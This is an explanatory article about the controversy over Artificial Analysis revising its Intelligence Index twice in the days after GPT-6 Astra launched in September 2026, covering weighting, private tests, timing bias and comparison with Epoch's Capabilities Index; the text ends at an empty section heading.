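# The dispute over Artificial Analysis's two Intelligence Index revisions after the GPT-6 Astra launch

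## The Intelligence Index and its revisions of September 2026

Artificial Analysis is a benchmarking company that tests AI models and publishes comparisons of their ability, speed and price. Its main measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, rates a language model's overall capability with a single number. In September 2026 the company changed the tests behind that number twice within four days of the launch of GPT-6 Astra, a new model from OpenAI. Astra had entered the index in joint fifth place, level with OpenAI's previous flagship. After the second change it shared first place. The company described the changes as planned improvements that it was bringing forward, but critics said it was revising the index because the result looked wrong.

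Most of the dispute concerns three models: GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's previous flagship GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out two days before Astra and led the index when Astra launched. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, set high expectations. It called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and reported 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI also charges 2.5 times as much for Astra as for Sol, so an index score that rated the two equally was bound to attract attention.

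### How the index is calculated

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The Intelligence Index is a composite index, a weighted average of several benchmark results. Its score is the sum of each result multiplied by its weight, and the weights total 100%. One unit of the score is an index point, so a model that gains 10 percentage points on a benchmark with a 10% weight gains only one index point.

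Artificial Analysis runs the benchmarks itself and commits in its methodology to testing all models under identical conditions, with the same prompting and scoring criteria. On most tests, a model's score is the share of tasks it gets right on the first attempt, averaged across runs when the company repeats the test.

Some tasks, such as writing a business report, have no single right answer, though, so graders can only judge whether one output is better or worse than another. For these tasks, AI judges compare two models' outputs at a time, and the company converts the verdicts into Elo ratings. The gap between two ratings implies an expected win rate, and on the usual scale a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the comparisons. To include Elo ratings in an average of percentages, the company subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. Fable 5.1's rating of 1,853 on GDPval-AA v2, a test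 of office tasks from many occupations, therefore becomes about 68%. Dividing by 2,000 shrinks a lead of 100 Elo points to 5 percentage points, which adds only 0.75 points to the index at a weight of 15%.

An invented example shows how the choice of tests and weights can change both scores and rankings. An index gives equal weight to a science exam, a coding test and a test of office work. Model P scores 93, 69 and 42 on them, and model Q scores 90, 60 and 51, so P leads by 68 to 67. If office work instead counts for half the index and the other two tests for a quarter each, Q leads by 63 to 61.5. Q also leads if the weights stay equal but a harder test of reading long documents replaces the exam. If P scores 30 on that test and Q scores 39, their averages become 47 and 50. Both averages are about twenty points lower than before, even though the models have not changed.

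Whoever builds a composite index has to decide how much coding should count relative to exam questions. No measurement can settle that, so the index had no neutral weighting before these changes. But the builder can choose the weights before seeing the results, which is why the timing of a revision matters.

### Terms needed to read the scores

In the invented index, the science exam barely separated P from Q because both had close to full marks. A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high on it that it no longer distinguishes them. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was an example in September 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) put Meta's new model at 94% on it, up from 90% for the version released a month earlier. Any later model could score at most 6 percentage points higher.

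A private test set, or held-out set, is a set of questions or answers that its owner keeps unpublished so that developers cannot train on them. This is meant to prevent gaming, where a benchmark score rises without a matching gain in general ability. A test set can be partly private, as with CritPt, a physics benchmark in the index for which only the solutions are unpublished.

Effort level is a setting for how much computation a model spends on reasoning before it answers, and "max" is the highest. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5.1 at its five effort levels, the model scored 58 on the index at the lowest level and 66 at max, where it wrote eleven times as much text. One model therefore has several index scores, and headlines nearly always quote the one for max.

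The label "with fallback" appears beside the Claude Fable models, which decline requests that Anthropic's safeguards flag as risky. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that anyone testing the earlier Fable 5 must either retry a declined request on another Claude model or score the task as a failure. Artificial Analysis uses another Claude model. For Fable 5.1, other Claude models produced about 4% of the output across the index. Their answers contributed slightly to its score, which would have been lower if the company had counted every declined task as failed.

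An index version is a fixed set of benchmarks, weights and grading rules, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable. Claude Fable 5's score, for example, changed with each version. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced it in June with a score of 64.9 under version 4.0. Its score was 60 under version 4.1 by early August, 62 under version 4.1.1 on 1 September, and 50 under version 4.3 a week later.

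Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.1.1 in August. It kept the same nine benchmarks as version 4.1, but moved one of them to a newer dataset and grader and changed the AI model that marks the answers on three others. In Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026), published on 5 August, the leading scores were 61 for Claude Opus 5, 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Under 4.1.1 each of the three scored 2 points more, and the Muse Spark 1.2 model rose by 3, from 54 to 57. Gaps of 2 or 3 points between models were central to the September dispute, yet this routine update had shifted scores by the same amount a few weeks earlier without a comparable dispute.

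### From the launch to version 4.3

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. 李 (2026), in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*, reported the model as just released at 06:01 on 4 September, Beijing time. Artificial Analysis published results at once, using version 4.1.1 of the Index. Astra at max effort scored 61, the same as Sol and 5 points below Fable 5.1.

OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* preserves part of the company's original write-up. According to the write-up, Astra used fewer tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) than Sol for similar performance on the Intelligence Index, but its higher price outweighed the saving. Astra cost $1.67 per index task, about three quarters more than Sol's $0.95.

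One day later, on 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2. It added two benchmarks, AA-Briefcase, which tests long office projects, and GDP.pdf, which tests the reading of professional documents, and it dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated. The weight of the "General" category, which covers knowledge, hallucination and long documents, rose from 18% of the index to 30%, and the other three categories each lost 4 percentage points. The company also fixed problems in the grading. For example, slow but correct programs no longer counted as failures in SciCode, a scientific programming test.

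Under version 4.2, Fable 5.1 scored 57 and Astra 55, which moved Astra up to second place. The announcement reported a 4-point gain for Astra over Sol, which implies that Sol scored about 51. Because the company rounds its scores, that figure could be off by a point in either direction.

Artificial Analysis had released version 4.3 by 7 September. It replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of computer work through typed commands, with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0. It also replaced τ³-Banking, a simulated bank-service task, with AutomationBench-AA, which covers a wider range of office workflows. The weights did not change. Astra and Fable 5.1 now both scored 53, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 51, Fable 5 at 50, Muse Spark 1.3 at 48 and Sol at 47.

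All scores in the table are for max effort, and those for Fable 5.1 are with fallback. The percentages are the weights of the new tests.

| Index version | Date in 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Tests added | Tests removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | In use at the launch, 3 September | 66 | 61 | 61 | None | None |
| 4.2 | 4 September | 57 | 55 | About 51 | AA-Briefcase (15%), GDP.pdf (10%) | GPQA Diamond |
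| 4.3 | By 7 September | 53 | 53 | 47 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%), AutomationBench-AA (5%) | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking |

Every score in the table fell over the two revisions. Astra rose in the ranking because its score dropped least, by 8 points, while Fable 5.1 lost 13 and Sol about 14. By version 4.3, tests added after launch day made up 40% of the index's weight.

The tie for first place is between rounded scores, and on a later comparison page Artificial Analysis also gave Fable 5.1 a 53 at "xhigh", the effort level just below max. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, quoted the company's estimate that the 95% confidence interval of an index score is less than ±1%, and asked what data justified it. Artificial Analysis says it based the estimate on repeating the same tests more than ten times on certain models. This measures the noise between runs but not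 the effect of choosing different tests, which in this case was several times larger.

OpenAI's launch post featured five benchmarks near the top, and two of them, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench, entered the index within four days. Developers tend to feature the tests on which a new model does well, so adding these two straight after the launch was likely to help Astra. The overlap does not show that OpenAI influenced the choice. Both were recent, demanding benchmarks that an index-maker would be considering anyway, and Artificial Analysis ran AutomationBench on private tasks with its own scoring rule.

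On 9 September the company replaced its launch-day article on Astra, which had found performance similar to Sol's, with a new one at the same address. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra scores 6 points higher than Sol and shares first place with Fable 5.1 at about 40% of that model's cost per task. Scores also changed on the company's separate Coding Agent Index, which rates models working inside programming tools. Astra trailed Fable 5.1 by 67 to 70 at launch, and the two were level at 62 on 9 September.

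Version 5, the larger overhaul from which the company said it was drawing these changes, followed on 27 October. Astra then ranked second with 57, one point behind Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

### Was Astra fifth or eighth?

Accounts of Astra's rank under the first score differ. Reports placed it joint fifth, while a launch-day copy of Artificial Analysis's model page, *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, listed it as number 8 of 202. Both can be correct because the two rankings count different things.

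On 3 September, taking each model at its highest-scoring effort level, four models scored above 61: Fable 5.1 at 66, Opus 5 at 63, and Fable 5 and Muse Spark 1.3 at 62 each. Astra shared fifth place with Sol and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6.

The model page uses a longer list. *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* shows that Artificial Analysis treats each effort level as a "model" with its own score, so those two releases alone fill ten entries. The 202 are the entries in Astra's price class, out of 643 in all. At least one extra entry scored higher than Astra, Fable 5.1 at xhigh effort with 65. Fable 5.1 at high effort and Opus 5 at xhigh probably did too; the latter must have scored between the 61 of the level below it and the 63 of max. Adding those three to the four models above puts Astra eighth. This is a reconstruction, but it fits the number exactly. Joint fifth is the fairer description of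 how many rival models had beaten Astra.

By either count, the result was uncomfortable for Artificial Analysis. It offers its index as a guide to which models are most capable, and OpenAI's most expensive flagship had scored level with the model it replaced. Within a day, Artificial Analysis had changed the index. The dates alone do not show why, since a company may have a revision ready for months and still time its release in response to an embarrassing score. The dispute is over whether the two revisions were planned improvements, reactions to an awkward result, or both.

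## The company's case: improvements already planned

When Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 on 4 September, it wrote that it had been planning and building parts of version 5 for months. Version 4 dated from January, and the company said it had "deliberately held back updates to keep the Index stable" while several major models came out. It said the leading models were now advancing so quickly that the index needed an immediate interim update to stay useful. It also said that more incremental releases would follow in the near future, which gave warning of version 4.3.

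When it announced version 4.3, Artificial Analysis said it was bringing forward only some of the changes planned for version 5, and that each one "stands on its own merits". It named three merits: closer resemblance to real work, less saturation and more protection against gaming. A change with those merits improves the index whichever model gains from it.

The company could have taken its argument further. If an index-maker knows that some of its tests are out of date and has better ones ready, keeping the old tests would give users a worse guide to which model to buy. Delaying the better tests because they happen to favour a newly launched model would also let results influence the choice of tests, which is what the critics object to.

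### Why remove a saturated test?

GPQA Diamond was the clearest candidate for removal. It counted for 6% of the index under the weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) published with version 4.1 in June. Muse Spark 1.3 had already scored 94% on the benchmark, so a later model with a perfect score would have gained only 0.36 index points over it there, a difference that rounding would often have hidden.

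The last few percentage points on a saturated test may not measure ability either. Once models answer nearly all the sound questions, more of the ones they miss are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys. The company found such faults in AA-LCR, its test of reasoning over long documents, and corrected them in version 4.2. GDP.pdf was far from saturated, with a best score of 33% in early September. At a weight of 10%, later models could still gain almost 7 index points from it.

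The company had also removed and replaced tests before Astra's public release. In June it removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, because the test no longer separated the leading models. In the same update it moved to harder versions of its terminal and customer-service tests, both of which it replaced again in version 4.3.

The change in ranking, though, came mostly from which tests took over the saturated tests' weight, rather than from saturation itself. Leading models have similar scores on a saturated test, so removing it lowers their index scores by about the same amount. A model with 90% on GPQA Diamond got 5.4 index points from it, and one with 94% got 5.6.

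### How private tests limit gaming

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the web, so published test questions and answers can end up in their training data, even by accident. A model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. In *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*, Pearl (2026) uses the term "benchmaxxing" for preparing models with old test questions from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where people share code and datasets.

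Keeping a test private makes that material unavailable. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) explains that Artificial Analysis withholds all 91 scored tasks, including their instructions, input files and grading criteria. The company released one extra, unscored project as a public example. For AutomationBench-AA, it uses 657 unpublished tasks from Zapier, the software company that created the benchmark.

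The private share of the index roughly tripled between June and October. Artificial Analysis said it doubled to 40% in version 4.2, which implies 20% in version 4.1, although the private weights published in June add up to 18%. The share then rose to 45% in version 4.3 and 60% in version 5. The table gives each benchmark's weight in percent. The figures for version 4.2 are inferred from the company's account of what it changed in 4.3.

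| Benchmark | 4.1 (June) | 4.2 (4 September) | 4.3 (by 7 September) | 5 (27 October) | Private? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 | Yes |
| CritPt | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Yes (solutions only before version 5) |
| GDP.pdf | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 | No |
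| Terminal-Bench (2.1, then 4.0 from version 4.3) | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 | No |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | No |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Diamond in version 5) | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 | No |
| GDPval-AA | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | No |
| SciCode | 8 | 10 | 10 | 0 | No |
| τ³-Banking | 14 | 5 | 0 | 0 | No |
| AA-LCR | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 | No |
| GPQA Diamond | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| **Private share** | **18** | **40** | **45** | **60** | |

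About a third of the increase in version 4.2 came from giving more weight to two tests already in the index: CritPt and AA-Omniscience, which measures factual knowledge and hallucination. AA-Briefcase accounted for the rest.

In September the company gave 40% of the index to new tests, but protection against gaming can justify only half of that weight. AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA, which are private, together account for 20 percentage points. GDP.pdf and Terminal-Bench 4.0 account for the other 20 and are public, so the company has to justify them by their difficulty and realism. It said that Terminal-Bench 4.0 has harder tasks, better instructions and recalibrated time limits. In a post on X, it added that it had also simplified the harness, the software through which a model carries out its commands, and that the new one does not favour any model.

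Keeping a test private also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for errors or bias, so they have to trust whoever runs it. For AA-Briefcase, that is Artificial Analysis, which also developed the benchmark and chooses the AI judges. Developers can still train on similar tasks because the public example shows the format, although a model that improves this way may really have become better at office work.

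Version 5 offers some evidence of how much gaming the private tests expose. When the private tests' share of the index rose to 60%, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fell from fourth place to ninth. Pearl connects the revision with the fight against benchmaxxing, but also quotes the physicist Stephen Hsu, who believes that Chinese developers have not made mathematics and science a priority. The test results fit Hsu's explanation better. Artificial Analysis found the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the leaders widest on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science, both of which have public questions. If the model had owed its earlier rank mainly to memorised answers, the gap should have been widest on the private tests.

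### Had the company planned these changes?

All four tests that entered the index in September existed before Astra's launch. Artificial Analysis announced AA-Briefcase on 18 June, eleven weeks before adding it. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reported that even the best model fully solved only 3% of the tasks. By July the company was reporting AA-Briefcase results alongside index scores when it reviewed new models. Its methodology page links to a paper on AutomationBench from April and one on GDP.pdf from July. OpenAI's launch post already included Terminal-Bench 4.0.

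The amount of work in version 4.2 also points to earlier preparation. Released one day after Astra's launch, it included results from two additional benchmarks, corrected answer keys for AA-LCR and recalibrated Elo scales for two tests. AA-Briefcase alone has 91 tasks, and strong models took about 20 minutes on each in June. A team could hardly have designed, run and checked all this overnight, but Artificial Analysis may have had longer. It published Astra's score on launch day, so it could have tested the model and seen the result some time before.

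Version 5 is the best evidence that the company meant the new tests to last. It kept all four new tests, three of them at the same weight, and they make up 35% of that version. It restored none of the tests the company had removed in September. If the company had picked the new tests only to help Astra, it would have had little reason to keep them seven weeks later in an index that Astra no longer led. The company also halved the weight of GDP.pdf, on which Astra had led in September.

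Still, version 5 came after the dispute, and a company that has publicly defended its choice of tests has a reason to stand by them. A list of planned tests published before 3 September would be much stronger evidence. The June article on AA-Briefcase did not mention adding it to the index, and Artificial Analysis (2026) did not mention a version 5 when it announced version 4.1.1 in August.

The weights fit the company's account less well than the tests do. Version 4.2 had moved weight from coding and scientific reasoning to the "General" category, and version 5 moved it back. Coding rose from 20% to 25%. Under the September categories, scientific reasoning rose from 20% to 35%, and "General" fell from 30% to 20%. In September, the company also raised SciCode's weight from 8% to 10% and fixed its grading, then dropped the test in October. The September weights therefore look more like a temporary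 arrangement than a first step toward version 5.

An interim version might have differed from version 5 for a practical reason. FrontierCode 2.0, which has 15% of the weight in version 5, comes from the AI company Cognition and tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code. Cognition launched it on 27 October, the same day version 5 came out, so Artificial Analysis could not have included the finished benchmark in September. That explains why it did not release all of version 5 then, but it could have left the category weights unchanged until the missing tests were ready.

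### Why that week?

Evidence that the company had planned the tests does not explain why it released them on 4 September. The company attributed the timing to the pace of new models, which was high. On 17 July, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted six developers with a model scoring 51 or more on the index, compared with two developers six weeks earlier. Four companies had released leading models within eight days. The pace did not slow after the revisions. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reported on 29 September that OpenAI had replaced a model it released the week before.

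The company's claim to have held back fits what it did over the summer. Between 16 June and 4 September its only update was version 4.1.1, which kept the same benchmarks, and it left AA-Briefcase out of the index even though the test was ready to use. But this would also fit if the company had not yet decided to add the test. The company also pointed out that version 4 was eight months old, which makes the index sound more out of date than it was. In June, less than twelve weeks before version 4.2, the company had upgraded three of the tests, removed another and changed the weights.

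New models launch so often that almost any revision to the index will closely follow a launch and help or hurt a new model. Version 4.1 came out a week after Claude Fable 5. The August update came a day after the company's results for Muse Spark 1.2, which gained more from the update than any other model. Version 5 came out the week after Kimi K3.1 Pro and lowered that model's ranking by five places. Waiting for a quiet week would therefore probably not have helped, and the one-day gap after Astra is weaker evidence of a reaction than it first appears.

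Artificial Analysis said it had been delaying changes to keep the index stable during major launches, but it dropped that policy on 4 September, the day after Astra's launch. The fast pace of releases was a good reason to stop waiting at some point in late summer, but the pace had been just as fast in July, when the company chose to wait. Critics say Astra's score prompted the change. Artificial Analysis did not give that score as a reason in either announcement, and it did not explain why the update was more urgent on 4 September than on 3 September, when it was still using the old version to rate Astra.

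## The critics' case: a revision prompted by the result

Critics believed that the company changed the index because Astra's score looked wrong. This objection can hold even if every new test was better than the one it replaced. If an evaluator brings in better tests only when it doubts a result, only the models it expects to do well get a second chance. Over time, the ranking drifts toward what the evaluator expected.

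### What people objected to

The first complaints were about the old index. The Korean news report *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?* (서, 2026) describes a Reddit user who asked on launch day how far anyone could trust an index that gave Astra the same score as Sol. It also quotes The Decoder's remark that the existing benchmark had missed Astra's real progress. By then OpenAI president Greg Brockman was calling the model a generational leap, and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang had said that artificial general intelligence had arrived. An anonymous Hacker News commenter asked whether Artificial Analysis's benchmarks were still worthwhile. Artificial Analysis therefore had a reputational reason to want a different result.

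After version 4.2 came out, anonymous Hacker News users began to criticise the revision itself. They made three separate complaints, but their comments don't show how many people shared them.

One commenter called the timing unfortunate and thought the update would have looked better before the launches of Fable 5.1 and Astra. The commenter did not allege anything improper, and guessed that Artificial Analysis would say no date was perfect.

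A more serious complaint came from another commenter, who wrote that the company had rushed out the update "so it fits what people expect" after realising that equal scores for Astra and Sol looked silly. The commenter agreed that the old index was bad and that Astra was much better than Sol, but still called the change unscientific. These views are compatible, because a company can improve a test for a bad reason.

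The remaining complaint, which does not depend on distrusting Artificial Analysis's motives, is that a ranking revised this often is a poor record of progress. The company lists nine versions for 2026 up to November, four of which began in September. One user asked how to see the previous version for comparison. On 9 September, Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* complained that other comparisons were still reporting a 66–61 win for Fable 5.1, when both models scored 53 on the current version.

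### How better tests can still bias a ranking

A simple example shows how the bias works. Models A and B are equally able, so each has a 1/2 chance of leading under any version of the index. The evaluator expects A to win. If A leads, the evaluator keeps the version. If A trails, the evaluator draws a new set of tests, once, and publishes whatever they show. A can end up ahead by leading at the start, or by trailing at the start and leading after the redraw:

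1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4

B ends up ahead only a quarter of the time, although none of the tests favours A. This happens even if the evaluator doesn't know how A will do on the new tests. If the evaluator redrew the tests a second time whenever A still trailed, A's chance of finishing ahead would rise to 7/8.

The example assumes that there are no ties, that the evaluator never redraws when A leads, and that the new result is independent of the old one. The last assumption is too strong for September. Versions 4.1.1 and 4.2 shared about two thirds of their weight, so a model that trailed on one would often trail on the other. If a redraw reversed the order only one time in five, the bias would be smaller but would remain, with A ending up ahead 60% of the time instead of 75%.

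None of this shows that Artificial Analysis followed such a rule. It shows what would happen to the ranking if the company did.

One Hacker News commenter defended reacting to surprising results, arguing that real experiments always work this way because researchers need to see results to find the flaws in a design. The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose now that one model really is better and leads under 80% of possible versions. A single version then gives the right order 80% of the time. If the evaluator correctly expects A to be better, redrawing once when A trails raises this to 96%. If B is really better, the same rule lowers it to 64%. Redrawing therefore makes the ranking more accurate on average if the evaluator's expectations are right more than half the time.

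But the redraw rule makes A's lead weaker evidence that A is the better model. With a single version, A leads 80% of the time if it is better and 20% of the time if it is worse, so a lead is four times as likely if A is better. With the redraw rule, the figures are 96% and 36%, so a lead is less than three times as likely. Readers consult an independent index to check what everyone already believes about a model. If the owner revises the index whenever it contradicts those beliefs, it is a weaker check, even if it is right more often.

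Artificial Analysis's main defence, that it had already planned the new tests, does not fully answer the critics. The company said it had held updates back through earlier launches, yet it released version 4.2 one day after Astra's launch. By its own account, it had improvements in preparation and no fixed release date, so it could choose the date after seeing Astra's score. That choice is enough to produce the bias in the example.

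The company also had some freedom in setting the weights. It published version 4.2 together with Astra's results on the two new tests, so it could have calculated the model's rank under several sets of weights before choosing one. There is no evidence that it did. Anthropic's models led AA-Briefcase, the new test with the most weight, which makes it an odd choice for anyone trying to raise Astra's rank.

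### Was September unusual?

If Artificial Analysis revised the index only when a result looked wrong, its earlier revisions should also have followed awkward results, but most did not.

Version 4.0, released in January 2026, dropped three tests that the best models had largely mastered, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. GPT-5.2 had scored almost 97% on one of them, a set of competition mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 led the new version, but OpenAI had released the model on 11 December, at least three weeks before the revision.

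Artificial Analysis released version 4.1 about a week after Claude Fable 5 launched in June. Fable 5 started nearly 5 points ahead of any other company's best model, and the gap hardly changed under version 4.1, where it scored 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 55. In this case, Artificial Analysis revised the index soon after a launch even though the new model's rank was not in question.

The table shows what happened to a recently launched model at five revisions from June to October. It leaves out versions 4.3.1 and 4.3.2, which changed only the AI judges and the way the company calculates Elo ratings.

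| Version | Recent launch | Time since launch | Under the old version | Under the new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Claude Fable 5 | About a week | First | First |
| 4.1.1 | Muse Spark 1.2 | One day after its results | 54 points | 57 points |
| 4.2 | GPT-6 Astra | One day | Joint fifth | Second |
| 4.3 | GPT-6 Astra | Four days at most | Second | Joint first |
| 5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About a week | Fourth | Ninth |

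New models did not always gain from the revisions. Kimi K3.1 Pro was within 3 points of the leader under version 4.3 but 12 points behind under version 5. A critic could reply that many people had expected the Chinese model to be further behind, so this revision also moved the index toward expectations. But critics could explain almost any change that way afterwards. Testing whether revisions follow expectations would require recording the expected ranking before each one.

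Artificial Analysis had also revised the index twice within four days in August 2025, releasing version 2.1 on 5 August and version 2.2 the next day. Version 3.0 followed less than four weeks later. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August, so Artificial Analysis had made the first two changes before the public saw the new model's score, the order the Hacker News commenter would have preferred in September. This order is only a partial safeguard, because an evaluator with early access to a model may know its score before the launch.

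At least eleven leading models came out between 9 June and 3 September: Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1; GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra; Grok 4.5 and 4.6; Muse Spark 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3; and Kimi K3. That is about one launch every eight days, so a revision on a random date would have had roughly a one-in-eight chance of coming the day after one. That chance is low enough to make the date suspicious, but coincidences with those odds are common.

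The September revision still differs from the earlier cases in 2026. Version 4.2 was a large revision, it came out one day after a score that people were openly mocking, and the company called the update "immediate". The company also linked the date to the pace of launches, so the dispute is whether it was reacting to many launches or to one embarrassing score. Evidence that the company had chosen the release date before anyone there saw Astra's results would answer the critics. Without it, both explanations fit the dates.

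### Would a fixed schedule help?

The Hacker News commenter who defended learning from results also warned that people adjust their methods after a bad result and leave them alone after a good one. The commenter suggested that Artificial Analysis commit to updating the index at fixed intervals, whatever the scores. This would remove the bias in the first example. If the evaluator redraws the tests on a set date whether A leads or trails, A's chance of ending up ahead returns to 1/2. In August, Artificial Analysis said that it makes "regular updates" to the index but gave no dates.

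Besides fixing the dates, the company would have to announce the tests and weights in advance, or it could still pick them at the last minute. Announcing them early would give developers time to prepare for any test with public questions, though private tests would reduce that risk.

The main drawback of fixed update dates is that the index becomes outdated between them. With updates on the first day of each quarter, Astra would have stayed level with Sol until 1 October, four weeks after Astra's launch. Buyers deciding whether to pay 2.5 times Sol's price would have had to rely on tests that Artificial Analysis already considered out of date. Some models would come and go between two updates, as GPT-6 Sol did in September.

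Tests also quickly become too easy. In January the best score on CritPt, the physics benchmark, was 11.6%. By October its creators had revised it, and Artificial Analysis used only 40 of the 70 new questions, because seven leading models had solved the other 30 on every attempt. An annual schedule would be too slow, and even a quarterly one might leave some tests saturated for weeks.

Grading errors also complicate a revision schedule. Before version 4.2, the SciCode grader stopped programs after 60 seconds and failed some that were correct but slow. The company raised the limit to 300 seconds. Waiting until the next quarter to fix such an error would make little sense, so a schedule would need an exception for corrections. But that exception would restore some of the bias, because evaluators look hardest for errors when a result surprises them and are more likely to find errors that hurt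 an admired model than errors that help it. Applying each correction to every model reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

An easier safeguard would be to publish old and new scores side by side for a few weeks after each revision. Artificial Analysis did something close to this in August, when it reported that most models had moved by less than a point and named the one that had gained the most. But the written announcements of versions 4.2 and 4.3 listed the changes to the tests and discussed only the new scores, even though Fable 5.1 dropped 9 points in the first revision.

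OpenAI's launch post for Astra shows how much worse an undocumented revision can be. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed several figures in the post within hours of publishing it. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available models performed. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that such late changes are not unusual, but that companies should report what changed in the assessment when they revise a number. Artificial Analysis met that standard in September by publishing its new tests and weights.

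Side-by-side scores would go further, because readers could see how much of a model's rise came from the new tests. The company could also still release better tests as soon as they were ready. But it would have to keep running its retired tests on new models for a while, and it would no longer have a single, simple number. In September, readers would have seen Astra level with Sol on one version and about 4 points ahead on the other, and could have judged which set of tests was closer to their own work.

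## Whether the first score understated GPT-6 Astra

Many critics of the revisions agreed with supporters that Astra's first score, level with GPT-5.6 Sol's, was too low. The Hacker News commenter who called the change unscientific also thought Astra was much better than Sol. If they were right about Astra, Artificial Analysis replaced a misleading ranking, even if its reason was bad; otherwise, it replaced a sound ranking with a more popular one.

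Not everyone who tested Astra would have agreed that the first score was too low. The French trade publication LeMagIT reported on 4 September that Vals AI, another independent evaluator, had also found no major advance.

The revisions also moved Astra ahead of Sol and level with Claude Fable 5.1. Evidence that Astra is better than Sol does not show that it is as good as Fable 5.1.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

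The closest outside equivalent to the Intelligence Index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. Artificial Analysis decides how much each test should count. Epoch AI instead estimates from the results how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates models. Its method gives each model one capability level, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. A model's expected score then follows an S-shaped curve:

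expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Because many models have been tested on many of the same benchmarks, Epoch can estimate the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Suppose two models have ECIs of 162 and 166, and a benchmark has a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.2. The models should score about 60% and 77% on it. On an easier benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 140, they should score 98.8% and 99.5%. A saturated test therefore has little influence on the comparison even if Epoch leaves it in, so the timing of test retirements affects the ECI less than it affects the Intelligence Index.

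Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the ECI ranked Astra first with 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 164 and Sol with 162. On a version of the ECI that uses only mathematics tests, Astra set a record of 170. On the software engineering version, it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

Measurement error could account for some of these gaps. The 90% intervals that Epoch AI published for several earlier models, including o1 and o3, are about 3 to 5 points wide. If the intervals for the September models are similar and their errors are independent, the difference between two scores has a margin of roughly 2 to 3.5 points either way. Astra's 4-point lead over Sol is just outside that margin, though rounding could shrink the lead by up to a point. Its 2-point lead over Fable 5.1 is too small to settle the order, and the 3-point gap in software engineering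 is borderline. These margins are rough, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that Epoch changed its statistical method in November to get "better-justified uncertainty estimates".

The 4-point lead over Sol is also modest. The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 4 points equal roughly three and a half months of progress, which is a normal step for a new flagship. That is hard to reconcile with either Greg Brockman's "generational leap" or no improvement at all.

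The two indices give different results partly because they include different tests. Version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index had no dedicated mathematics test, although Humanity's Last Exam contains some mathematics questions. The ECI includes mathematics benchmarks, where Astra is strongest. The ECI's method requires scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch leaves out Elo-style benchmarks such as WebDev Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. That rule would also exclude the Elo ratings from GDPval-AA, an office-task test that version 4.1.1 counted and on which Astra did worse than Sol. Neither September revision added a mathematics test, so if the lack of one had lowered Astra's score, the revisions did not correct that.

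The ECI is not fully independent of OpenAI either, because it uses some scores from developers' own reports. Epoch acknowledges that these scores may be cherry-picked, and reduces that risk by running tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the harness

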